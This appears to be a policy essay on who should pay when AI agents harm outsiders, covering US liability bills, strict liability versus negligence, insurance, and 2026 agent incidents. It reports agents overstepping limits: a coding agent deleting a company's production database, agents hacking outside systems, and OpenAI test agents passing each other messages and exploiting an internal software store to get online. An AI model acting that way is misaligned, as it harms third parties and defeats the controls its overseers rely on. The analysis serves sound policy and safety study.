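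To decide whether a model was defective, the court would consider whether people could control it in practice. For a model that asks before acting, that might mean approving each action. For one that acts under supervision, it means monitoring it in real time and being able to intervene. For one that acts autonomously within limits, it means setting those limits in advance, monitoring it and being able to stop it. A technical control that nobody could practicably use does not rule out a finding of defect. This is a better test than most courts have applied to harassment policies, because it depends on whether a person could have prevented the harm.

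But this bill is a poor fit for a deployer's supervision duty. The court would consider the safety procedures of everyone in the chain only to decide whether the model was defective. If it was, a distributor could owe the full $80,000 even if it had supervised its agent well. Otherwise, the distributor would owe nothing under the bill, even if it had never checked the agent's logs. Only developers must keep records for six years, and only they face an adverse inference if the records are missing. A version for deployers would need to put the same duty on the firm that holds the permission settings and the alerts.

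### Bills that require fault

The AI Agent Accountability Act, announced by Senators Hawley and Murphy, covers only hacking (Targeted News Service, 1 October 2026). It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against computer crime, which already lets some victims sue. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, because that standard was written for human perpetrators (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). If a firm's agent breaks into a stranger's system unprompted, the firm usually did not intend it.

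A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), gives the fullest account of the bill's standards. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Before the announcement, Roll Call described the plan as covering reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users, so the standard for developers may have become stricter during drafting.

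On this account, a developer would be liable for something like negligence, but an operator only for much worse conduct. A distributor that saw its agent try leaked passwords and left it running might be liable, while one that never read the logs probably would not be. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but failing to look is not enough. The bill would therefore give operators the same reason not to check on their agents that German law gives parents not to check on their children, and a firm has fewer other reasons to check than a parent does.

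The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, from Senators Durbin and Hawley, is a product liability bill that also covers financial losses. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists it as S. 2937, introduced on 29 September 2025. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express warranty, and strictly liable if its product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. A deployer would be liable like a developer only if it substantially modified the product or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it.

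The distributor neither modified nor misused the agent, since a purchasing agent is meant to buy things like valves. If the developer was a party to the case, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss the distributor on request, however poorly the distributor had supervised the agent. The warehouse could probably still bring a negligence claim under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. It might have no claim under the bill itself. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but its text gives individuals and attorneys general the right to sue, and "individual" in American statutes usually means a human being.

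Under the AI LEAD Act, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. A deployer that bought its agent from an unreachable foreign company would then take on strict liability for the product's defects. This gives deployers good reason to buy from a developer that can pay damages, and to supervise the agent closely if they don't.

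The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, is the bill that comes closest to a general duty for deployers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. That would help the warehouse establish that the distributor owed it a duty, but the warehouse might still have to prove a breach.

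Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act contains familiar supervision duties, but they protect the user. A draft from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would require agents that act for users on online platforms to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records. Agents could not delegate their authority without the user's express consent. The user would receive the records and could have the agent delete them, which could destroy the evidence an outsider needs. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill, now S. 5051, does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user.

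Other proposals would protect developers. According to NBC News, Senator Lummis's bill would shield them from liability unless they acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct, while licensed professionals who use AI would remain responsible for their advice. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools. If Congress took that approach, deployers might be the only remaining defendants.

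| Proposal | Who would pay | When they would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | Always, if the model causes catastrophic harm | Model bill, July 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | When their agents cause harm, though the standard of liability is unclear | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | When their models take unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |
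| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, distributors and deployers | If the model was defective and their conduct was a proximate cause | Model bill, July 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Operators that knew of reckless hacking; developers that lacked reasonable safeguards | Announced October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | For careless design, poor warnings, broken warranties or defects; deployers after modification or misuse, or in place of an unreachable developer | Introduced September 2025 |
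| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers | If they breach a duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |

### Why a careful firm might have to pay

The Future of Life Institute's most practical argument is that victims cannot prove fault without access to the evidence. This also applies to claims against deployers, since the warehouse has no access to the distributor's logs. But it is an argument against making the victim prove fault, and a due-care defence also removes that burden by requiring the firm to prove it was careful. The institute's own product liability bill uses a still milder remedy, the adverse inference from missing records. Supporters of full strict liability need to explain why a firm should pay even after it has proved that it was careful.

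One reason for strict liability is that some risk remains even when people take reasonable care. The ARCH Act's findings compare frontier AI to other activities whose danger reasonable care cannot eliminate. A blasting contractor can take every proper precaution and still crack a neighbour's wall, and the law makes the contractor pay because the neighbour gains nothing from the blasting. The same reasoning applies to the warehouse, which gains nothing from the distributor's cheaper purchasing.

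Another reason is Shavell's point about activity levels, which Houston law professor Gabriel Weil applies to AI in the magazine Noema. If Weil ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he had been speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle. He expects that courts hearing AI cases would likewise not ask whether it was reasonable to train and deploy systems with poorly understood capabilities and goals. In the distributor's case, a court would probably examine the filter and the alerts, but not whether an agent should have been buying valves at night.

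An Institute for Law & AI commentary on SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill, argues that strict liability merely makes AI companies pay for the harm and risk they create. It calls for strict liability at least where the harm comes from the danger of building systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behaviour. That category is hard to apply to deployers, because whether their activity is abnormally dangerous depends partly on how they supervise the agent. A purchasing agent confined to twelve websites is much less dangerous than the same model with a web browser and a list of passwords.

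### Why fault might still matter

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, partly on the basis of misuse and external benefits. A charity's agent might, for example, find and repair security flaws in free software, making millions of people safer but earning the charity nothing. If the charity had to pay whenever a repair went wrong or someone misused the agent, it would bear the costs of its work without receiving most of the benefits, and it might stop. Under negligence, it could continue as long as it took care.

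A supporter of strict liability can answer that donors or the government should pay for useful work, since it seems arbitrary to make the companies whose systems are broken pay for it. But legislators might impose the liability and never provide the subsidy, and negligence could then be the better of two imperfect rules. The lack of a subsidy matters less for the distributor, which keeps most of the savings from its purchasing agent or shares them with its customers.

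Ramakrishnan would address the problem of proof by adding a malfunction doctrine to negligence. In American product cases, a jury can sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself, so someone whose new car loses its brakes on the first day does not have to find the faulty part. The AI LEAD Act includes a version of this rule, which applies only when the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. The warehouse could similarly argue that a purchasing agent that logs in with a stranger's password has plainly malfunctioned.

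The inference works better against the developer than against the distributor. The break-in suggests that something was wrong with the agent, but a badly trained agent can do harm even when its deployer is careful. The break-in is evidence against the distributor only if working supervision would normally have prevented it, as the Cologne judges thought a working block would have kept file-sharing software off a boy's computer. The doctrine would be close to a due-care defence if deployers could rebut the inference by proving their care, and would amount to strict liability for malfunctions if they couldn't.

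Ramakrishnan also considers how liability rules affect information and reputation. A negligence trial can reveal what a company did wrong, and its customers may then leave, whereas a strictly liable company can pay without anyone examining its conduct. Public scrutiny is therefore an advantage of fault-based law. But most American civil claims settle, often confidentially, and victims without evidence may never sue, so the public may not learn what the company did.

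Insolvency is a more serious problem for strict liability, since firms that cannot pay tend to take better care under a fault-based rule. The ARCH Act applies only to the largest harms, which developers are least likely to be able to pay for. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for $1 billion of damage, but no company could pay for a pandemic.

Weil has proposed using punitive damages in smaller cases to make developers pay for the risk of disasters whose damages they could never cover. Suppose a flaw causes $1 million of damage but had a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion, which the developer could never have paid. A court could add 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million to the award. This would require a change in the law, because American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Courts would also have to estimate the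 chance of a disaster that did not happen.

A small distributor with $200,000 in the bank will worry about a single $80,000 judgment even if the chance is tiny, so it may give up an agent that would be worth having on average. The simple economic model misses this because it assumes that firms care only about average costs. Insurance could solve the problem if insurers offer suitable cover at a reasonable price. Without it, strict liability would favour big firms, which can absorb an occasional loss. But a fault-based rule would leave the $80,000 loss with the warehouse whenever the distributor was not at fault, and the warehouse may be just as small.

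### A harm that nobody foresaw

Suppose the distributor has done everything right this time. Its agent can reach only the twelve approved suppliers, a monitor reads each step, and someone checks the logs every month. The agent has started abbreviating its delivery notes. One night a supplier's system forwards a note to a small haulier, whose dispatch software reads an abbreviation as an instruction to cancel the day's other jobs. A load of frozen food thaws, and the haulier loses $80,000. Nobody had seen an agent cause harm this way before, and the developer's tests had not revealed the risk.

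The haulier loses under negligence. It also loses under a due-care defence, because the distributor has excellent evidence that it took due care. The Hawley-Murphy bill does not apply, since nobody hacked anything, and the harm is far too small for the ARCH Act. The distributor pays only under a simple rule of strict liability for deployers.

Even strict liability has limits. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting vibrations frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. Washington's Supreme Court refused to hold the blaster strictly liable, because that was not the kind of harm that makes blasting dangerous. A judge might reason the same way about harm caused by a misread delivery note. A legislature that wanted deployers to be strictly liable for unexpected kinds of harm would have to say so clearly.

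The defenders of fault are right that making the distributor pay would not improve its precautions here. Say that each agent has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing some surprise of this size, which comes to $80 of expected harm, and that no known precaution affects it. Under strict liability, the distributor's yearly cost per agent is then

x + p(x) × L + $80

where x is what it spends on supervision and p(x) × L is the expected harm that supervision can reduce. The $80 is the same whatever x is, so it makes no difference to how much supervision the distributor buys.

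The liability rule does affect how many agents the distributor runs. Suppose the fortieth agent is worth $50 a year after all other costs but exposes strangers to $80 of expected harm. A strictly liable distributor will not run it, because it would have to pay for that harm. A distributor with a due-care defence will run it and gain $50. The effect is small in this example, but it would grow with the number of agents and the size of the unexpected harms.

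Strict liability would also create a market for better tools. If firms run 20,000 such agents, surprises cost $1.6 million a year. A new monitor that prevented half of them would save $800,000 a year, so it would be worth inventing for $1 million. Strictly liable deployers would pay up to $40 a year per agent for it. Courts can hardly require a monitor that does not exist, and until they required it, deployers with a due-care defence would have no financial reason to buy it.

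A fault-based rule can encourage some research if it is demanding enough. The Frontier AI Product Liability Act would let a court find a model defective for shortcomings in control, safety procedures or testing, even if the developer had kept up with the state of the art. But a court would still have to decide what research the developer should have done, whereas strict liability leaves that decision to the company.

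The argument about activity and research assumes that the total cost of surprises can be predicted, even though no single surprise can be. A distributor cannot respond to an $80 cost that nobody can estimate. Insurers should eventually be able to estimate it roughly from experience with many agents, but their price for a new kind of agent would be little more than a guess. If the guess is too high, deployers will leave useful agents switched off, and if it is too low, strict liability will restrain deployment less than its supporters hope.

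The two effects also support holding different parties liable. With forty agents, the distributor would save only $1,600 a year from the better monitor, so it would never pay to invent one. A developer liable for all 20,000 agents would save the full $800,000 and might build the monitor itself. But only the distributor decides whether to run the fortieth agent, and it will bear the $80 only if it is liable or the developer's price includes it.

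## Insurance as a substitute for supervision duties or a supplement to them

A deployer with liability insurance pays a yearly premium, and the insurer compensates outsiders harmed by the deployer's agents. Outsiders can then collect even when the deployer is a small firm, and the firm no longer has to fear that one rare accident will ruin it. But a firm that doesn't pay for its accidents has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance can replace a legal duty to supervise agents only if insurers make up for this by checking what their customers do.

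### Cover that depends on liability, and funds that do not

Most liability cover for businesses is voluntary. The distributor decides whether to buy cover and how much, and the insurer pays only what the distributor legally owes. If the warehouse cannot prove negligence, the insurer owes it nothing. A due-care defence would protect the insurer too, as it protects the insurers of German parents.

Compulsory insurance, which most countries have for cars, makes it more likely that victims can collect. It still needs a liability rule, because the insurer pays only if the policyholder is liable. It also needs enforcement, since about one in seven American drivers has no insurance even though nearly every state requires it. Britain and the EU countries have bodies that pay people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. A similar body for AI agents could pay outsiders who never find out whose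 agent harmed them.

A no-fault compensation fund needs no liability rule. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes such funds as a net that gives victims swift relief without assigning fault. The law has to define only which harms qualify and where the money comes from. Since 1974, a public scheme in New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries, whoever caused them, and the law bars most claims for damages in return. An American fund for people injured by vaccines gets its money from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Both schemes cover injuries to people, so a fund for agents would need broader terms to compensate the warehouse.

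Such a fund can badly weaken a firm's incentive to supervise its agents. Suppose 1,000 firms like the one in the earlier example share a fund's costs equally. A firm that drops its limits and monitor saves $30,000 a year and adds $80,000 to expected harm, but pays only $80 of that. The fund could charge riskier firms more, but it would then have to inspect them as an insurer does.

Alternatively, the fund could pay the victim and then try to recover the money from the deployer. This would bring back a liability rule, with the fund as claimant. A due-care defence would then be easier to justify, because the warehouse would already have its $80,000. The distributor's evidence of supervision would affect only whether it had to repay the fund.

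### How an insurer can get a firm to supervise

An insurer can start by refusing to cover firms that lack basic controls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists questions an insurer should ask, such as whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, and who in the firm is in charge of the risk. Three of the paper's authors, including the lead, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures agents, so they have an interest in this market's growth.

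One practice they describe is a "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating with the outside world or making important changes inside the firm. The distributor's agent presumably had all three, since it read strangers' web pages, used the company's account details and placed orders. The filter that confined it to twelve suppliers' sites would have largely kept it from reading untrusted material.

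Premiums can reward controls that go beyond the minimum. The formula in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* multiplies the chance of a failure by its likely cost and by how much the firm uses the agent, then adjusts for the agent's safeguards, the industry and the risk that many firms fail together. Records of past accidents go out of date quickly, so the insurer would estimate the chance of failure by testing the agent on realistic tasks. It would estimate the worst losses by attacking the agent to see what it could be made to do. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

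*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing the risk in much finer detail, using records of what an agent did for a particular customer on a particular task. But those records are often poor. Li, an actuary, points in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* to thin audit trails and to agents that may behave differently when given the same task twice.

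After selling the policy, the insurer can audit the firm and charge more at renewal if the firm hasn't fixed the problems found in the audit. It can set a deductible, the part of each loss that the firm pays itself. It can also refuse to pay if the firm switched off a monitor it had promised to run. That gives the firm a strong reason to leave the monitor on, but it could leave the victim unpaid because of something the firm did. Compulsory motor insurance often avoids this by requiring the insurer to pay the victim first and letting it recover the money from the driver afterward.

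### The firm with $2.5 million, now insured

In the earlier example, a firm with $2.5 million of assets had an agent that might cause a $5 million loss. Under strict liability, the firm chose limits without a monitor because it could lose only half as much as its victim. Suppose the law now requires the firm to carry $5 million of insurance. The table is based on a premium equal to the insurer's expected loss, with nothing added for the insurer's own costs.

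| Firm's expected yearly cost under strict liability | No supervision | Limits | Limits and monitoring | Limits, monitoring and audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50,000 | $35,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Compulsory cover, premium tied to supervision | $100,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Compulsory cover, flat premium of $100,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 | $130,000 | $145,000 |

If the insurer can see how the firm supervises its agent, limits plus monitoring cost the firm $50,000 ($30,000 for supervision and $20,000 for the premium), while limits alone cost $60,000 ($10,000 for supervision and $50,000 for the premium). The firm therefore buys monitoring, as a firm that could pay the whole loss would. It also turns down the deployment worth only $40,000, which it would have run without insurance.

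The firm probably wouldn't have bought this cover voluntarily, because its cheapest option without insurance costs $35,000 and full cover raises that to $50,000. Fear of ruin or pressure from customers might persuade it to pay the extra $15,000, but many small firms would decline, which is the main argument for making cover compulsory.

With a flat premium, the firm has no financial reason to spend money on supervision. The insurer expects this and has to charge $100,000, the expected harm from an unsupervised agent. Deployments worth between $50,000 and $100,000 then stop, although they would be worth having with proper supervision. However, Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that even premiums based on a company's size and scale of deployment discourage excessive activity, which a due-care defence does not.

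With a flat premium, adding a deductible would not lead the firm to buy the monitor. As before, the firm would buy it only if it stood to lose at least about $3.3 million, and it doesn't have that much.

Tying the premium to supervision requires inspections, and those cost money too. Adding the monitor to the limits lowers total costs by $10,000 a year. If checking that the monitor is running costs the insurer more than that, insuring the firm with limits alone is cheaper. Insurers will therefore supervise small deployers only if the checking is mostly automatic. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could get the information from model and cloud companies, which can already see, for example, which tools a customer's agent uses and whether the customer has turned off content filters.

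The insurer also cares about claims, which may not match the harm done. In the earlier example where monitoring made accidents easier to trace, limits alone would still be cheaper because the premium would reflect only the accidents that outsiders could trace, so the firm and its insurer would both prefer to know less about accidents. Under a due-care defence, they might also prefer a supervision programme that existed only on paper, if courts usually accepted it.

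Trout describes something similar in cyber insurance, where insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because the findings could have become evidence of negligence.

### What deployers can buy in late 2026

Many businesses don't know whether their existing insurance covers their agents. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents lay in "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some in the industry have noted that AIUC benefits from alarm about this. But there is little doubt about the basic problem, because most policies still in use were written for other risks.

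Insurers are now removing some of that silent cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and property damage that a business causes. The exclusion applies to any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including code, a definition that includes most agents. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance also filed exclusions, and American regulators had approved over 80% of such forms by the time *Underwriting the Agent Economy* appeared in July.

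*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' wording still didn't address AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies. Both reports can be true because the new exclusion forms are optional. Even without an exclusion, the warehouse might get little from a general liability policy, since the standard American form doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property.

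Specialist policies fill part of the gap. Lloyd's of London introduced cover for losses from AI hallucinations in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. A policy from the insurer Cowbell, on sale from 1 January 2027, is aimed at small and medium-sized American firms that use agents. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists triggers that include an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or failing to operate within established controls. The purchasing agent's break-in would probably trigger the policy.

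Whether Cowbell would then pay the warehouse is less clear. Its cover for outsiders' claims may include property damage resulting from "an autonomous digital action", so the answer depends largely on whether wiped records count as property. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*), which generally means that state regulators have not approved its terms and that state guarantee funds won't pay claims if the insurer fails. A compulsory scheme would probably have to require both approved terms and guarantee fund protection.

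Standalone AI policies offer limits of up to $50 million, which Trout and colleagues consider far too low for the largest companies. That limit would be ample for the distributor, whose obstacles are more likely to be price and exclusions.

Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that a startup called Harbor raised $10 million to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. Combining supervision with insurance is attractive because a company that pays for the accidents its monitor misses has a reason to improve the monitor. But Harbor's plans are not yet evidence that the approach works.

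AIUC ties its insurance to AIUC-1, a standard it launched in 2025 and revises every quarter. To be certified, a firm must install specific safeguards, and its agent must reach set scores in tests that an outside party repeats each quarter. Other standards require less proof that controls work. For false outputs, for example, ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a firm to define and document how it will check its system but sets no score. A firm could meet that requirement largely with paperwork, but would have trouble faking a test result.

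An agent that passes the test can still fail in ways the test doesn't measure. AIUC also has mixed motives, because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. An insurer that pays claims wants a strict test, but a company that sells certificates wants its customers to pass. There seems to be no published evidence on whether certified agents cause fewer accidents.

Claims data of any kind are scarce. Rosanes cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. The survey doesn't measure how often agents cause losses or how large those losses are, and public databases of AI incidents rarely include dollar amounts. American regulators make insurers report their cyber business separately, and a similar requirement for AI would at least show how many policies exist.

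### Whether insurers reduce harm

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurance as regulation in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that insurers do much of a safety regulator's work by setting conditions, inspecting premises and charging more for risky behaviour. Insurers also have data on many accidents, and they lose money if they judge the risks badly. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), Lior similarly expects insurers to encourage caution while courts are still deciding who is liable for AI.

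Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think this case is overstated. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), they argue that insurers often do little to make policyholders safer. Finding out which precautions work is expensive, and competitors can copy what an insurer learns. An insurer can also make money by predicting losses accurately without preventing any. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have since raised similar doubts about AI insurance, and Trout, replying to them, agrees that insurance won't work well as governance without help from public policy.

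Compulsory motor insurance provides one test. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many of them began to require it. They used the new laws to isolate changes in how many drivers had insurance, because states with many insured drivers differ from states with few in other ways that affect road deaths. They found that each percentage point fall in the share of uninsured drivers led to about 2% more deaths, and that deaths rose by several per cent in states that adopted no-fault laws, which limited drivers' liability for the accidents they caused.

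The effect of insurance is surprisingly large, since careless drivers risk their own lives as well as their money. States may also have changed other traffic policies when they made insurance compulsory. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that compulsory insurance makes people careful. Motor insurers in those years could see a driver's age and past accidents but not how the driver drove, so their premiums were closer to the flat premium in the example than to the one tied to supervision.

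Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) found a more encouraging result for petrol stations, whose owners must be able to pay for cleaning up leaks from their underground fuel tanks. Michigan had a public fund that covered these costs until the 1990s, when it closed the fund and owners had to turn to private insurers. Leaks then fell by more than 20% compared with neighbouring states that kept their funds. The insurers charged more for old, leak-prone tanks, so owners replaced them.

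An insurer can check the age of a tank much more easily than whether a driver is paying attention. Similarly, it can check an agent's permission limits more easily than whether a person is reading alerts attentively. Insurers are therefore likely to be better at getting deployers to constrain agents than at getting their staff to keep watching them.

### What cyber insurance achieved

Cyber insurance is the closest recent comparison, since it covers fast-changing software risks and insurers had little past data. For years they relied on long annual questionnaires, which customers often answered wrongly. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that insurers struggled to identify which security controls reduced risk most, even as the questionnaires grew more detailed. Many insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication.

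Trout and colleagues think that the best cyber insurers prevent losses. Their evidence is loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Among the top 20 American groups, the quarter of insurers with the lowest ratios averaged 29% over several years. The gap between them and the worst quarter widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a surge in ransomware attacks. But an insurer can also have a low loss ratio because it charges more or picks safer customers, so these figures don't show that anyone became safer.

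In a German survey, cyber losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. But firms that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with, and insurers may have turned away the riskiest applicants. Cyber insurers also took many years to agree on basic controls. A government that replaced supervision duties with insurance today would be relying on insurers to learn about agents much faster.

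Even when a business has cyber insurance, the policy covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach. Voluntary insurance for AI agents could easily develop the same way, with policies that pay mainly for the deployer's own losses and leave outsiders to sue for theirs.

### When one model fails everywhere

Insurers can cope with many accidents if they are independent. Suppose 10,000 deployers each have a 0.4% yearly chance of causing a $5 million loss. Insurers can expect about 40 accidents and $200 million in claims a year. In a bad year there might be 60 accidents, so another $100 million in reserve would nearly always be enough.

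Now suppose that all 10,000 firms use the same model, and that the only danger is a hidden flaw that makes every agent do damage at the same time, once in 250 years. Each firm's yearly risk is still 0.4%, and the average yearly cost is still $200 million. But in the year that happens, the insurers owe $50 billion. Charging each firm a fair premium doesn't solve this, because the insurers need access to $50 billion before the accident happens.

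This example is extreme, but according to Trout and colleagues, three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use. They add that many businesses keep a second company's model ready as a backup, and that developers often fix flaws quickly. A backup helps most when a model stops working, and less when the model keeps working and does something harmful, because the damage may be done before anyone thinks of switching.

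Insurers protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend the exclusion for now but admit that it is hard to apply. To use it against the distributor, the insurer would have to establish whether the break-in came from the model or from how the distributor had set up the agent, which may be impossible without detailed logs. The exclusion would also remove cover for the accidents that a deployer can do least about. If legislators allow it in compulsory policies, the developer would have to be liable for those accidents, because otherwise no one who could afford to pay damages would be.

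Another weakness of compulsory cover is that insurers may withdraw or restrict it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Trout says cost them $32.5 billion, insurers quickly limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Building projects stalled because lenders required the insurance, and the American government had to step in. If the law required cover for every agent, a similar retreat could force thousands of firms to switch off their agents at once, including firms whose agents had caused no harm.

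### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when insurers could not cover the worst possible accident and utilities would not build reactors without insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators had to carry as much private insurance as they could get, and the government promised to pay up to $500 million more. In 1975 Congress began to replace that promise with payments from the industry.

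Trout and colleagues describe the present scheme as three layers. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident. Reactor operators together cover roughly the next $13 billion, paying well over $100 million per reactor, but only after an accident happens. The third layer is a loose government commitment, in which the Act caps the industry's liability and Congress undertakes to decide what further compensation to provide. In a serious accident, operators must give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

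The scheme has never faced an accident that exhausted the first layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The shared second layer gives each operator a reason to care about the other operators' safety, and the insurers also inspect plants. The insurers seem to have understood the risk fairly well. Trout reports that they estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 years.

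Critics see the cap as a subsidy, because the industry doesn't pay for the worst accidents it might cause. A cap on liability for AI would likewise encourage deployers to take less care and to use agents more.

The second layer would suit developers better than deployers. The American nuclear industry has fewer than a hundred reactors, so their operators can monitor one another. A distributor cannot monitor thousands of other firms' purchasing agents, so its share of a common pool would be another flat premium. A pool of model developers could cover losses from a flaw that makes many deployers' agents fail together, while the deployers' own insurers cover ordinary accidents.

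A legislature must also decide how widely to require cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours a narrow and deep insurance mandate for frontier AI over a broad and shallow one. A law that made every business with an agent buy a small policy would be broad and shallow, and insurers would have little reason to inspect most policyholders. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests that premiums should rise with an agent's autonomy and that regulators should require a minimum level of cover. A legislature could apply that minimum only to agents with risky permissions, such as open access to the internet. The distributor could then avoid the requirement by installing the filter, which costs $2,000 a year.

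## What supervision caught and missed in the agent incidents of 2026

Insurers, courts and legislators need to know which kinds of supervision prevent harm, but they have few accidents to learn from, because firms rarely publish what their agents did wrong and when a filter prevents an accident there is nothing to report. But in 2026, three organisations published detailed accounts of agents that had attacked outsiders' systems, and the founder of a small software company described how an agent had deleted the company's data.

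The three organisations are OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They know far more about AI than a building-supplies distributor does, and they had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Their accounts are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary deployers' agents cause harm, or how much harm ordinary supervision prevents. They are more useful for working out who noticed when an agent went wrong, and what would have stopped it.

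| Incident | Deployer | How the deployer found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database, April | PocketOS | Probably from the outage | Probably short |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | OpenAI | A security alert, then a comparison of evidence with Hugging Face | Nine days |
| Four break-ins, the earliest in January | Anthropic | A search of old records | Up to about seven months |
| Attack on an open-source project, July | AISI | A general security alert | Up to three days |

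### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, later wrote on social media that the agent had deleted the production database, which held the live data PocketOS's clients relied on, and that the systems of its cloud provider, Railway, had then wiped the backups (Tom's Hardware, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*). The disruption lasted over 30 hours and effectively stopped business for some clients, although PocketOS eventually got the data back (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*).

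Crane blamed the agent, the model and Railway. But PocketOS was the deployer, and the agent could delete the database only because PocketOS had granted or failed to protect the access it used, even if that access was wider than the company realised. Someone who had booked through one of PocketOS's clients would have been an outsider, but the clients themselves were not, because they had contracts with the company.

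OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task. Limiting the agent's access would most plausibly have prevented the harm. This is a safe inference, because an agent without the power to delete live data cannot do so, however badly it misreads a task. A backup beyond the agent's reach would probably have shortened the outage.

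Nobody reading alerts could have reacted within nine seconds, so a monitor would have helped only if it checked commands before they ran. An audit of the agent's access might have revealed the danger in advance if the auditor had also asked what would happen to the backups.

### OpenAI had weeks of warnings

OpenAI built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Lawmakers cited the break-in when they proposed new liability rules. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, without the filters that protect its products. They had no direct internet access but could fetch software from an internal store. They used this store to leave messages for one another, and later exploited flaws in it to get online.

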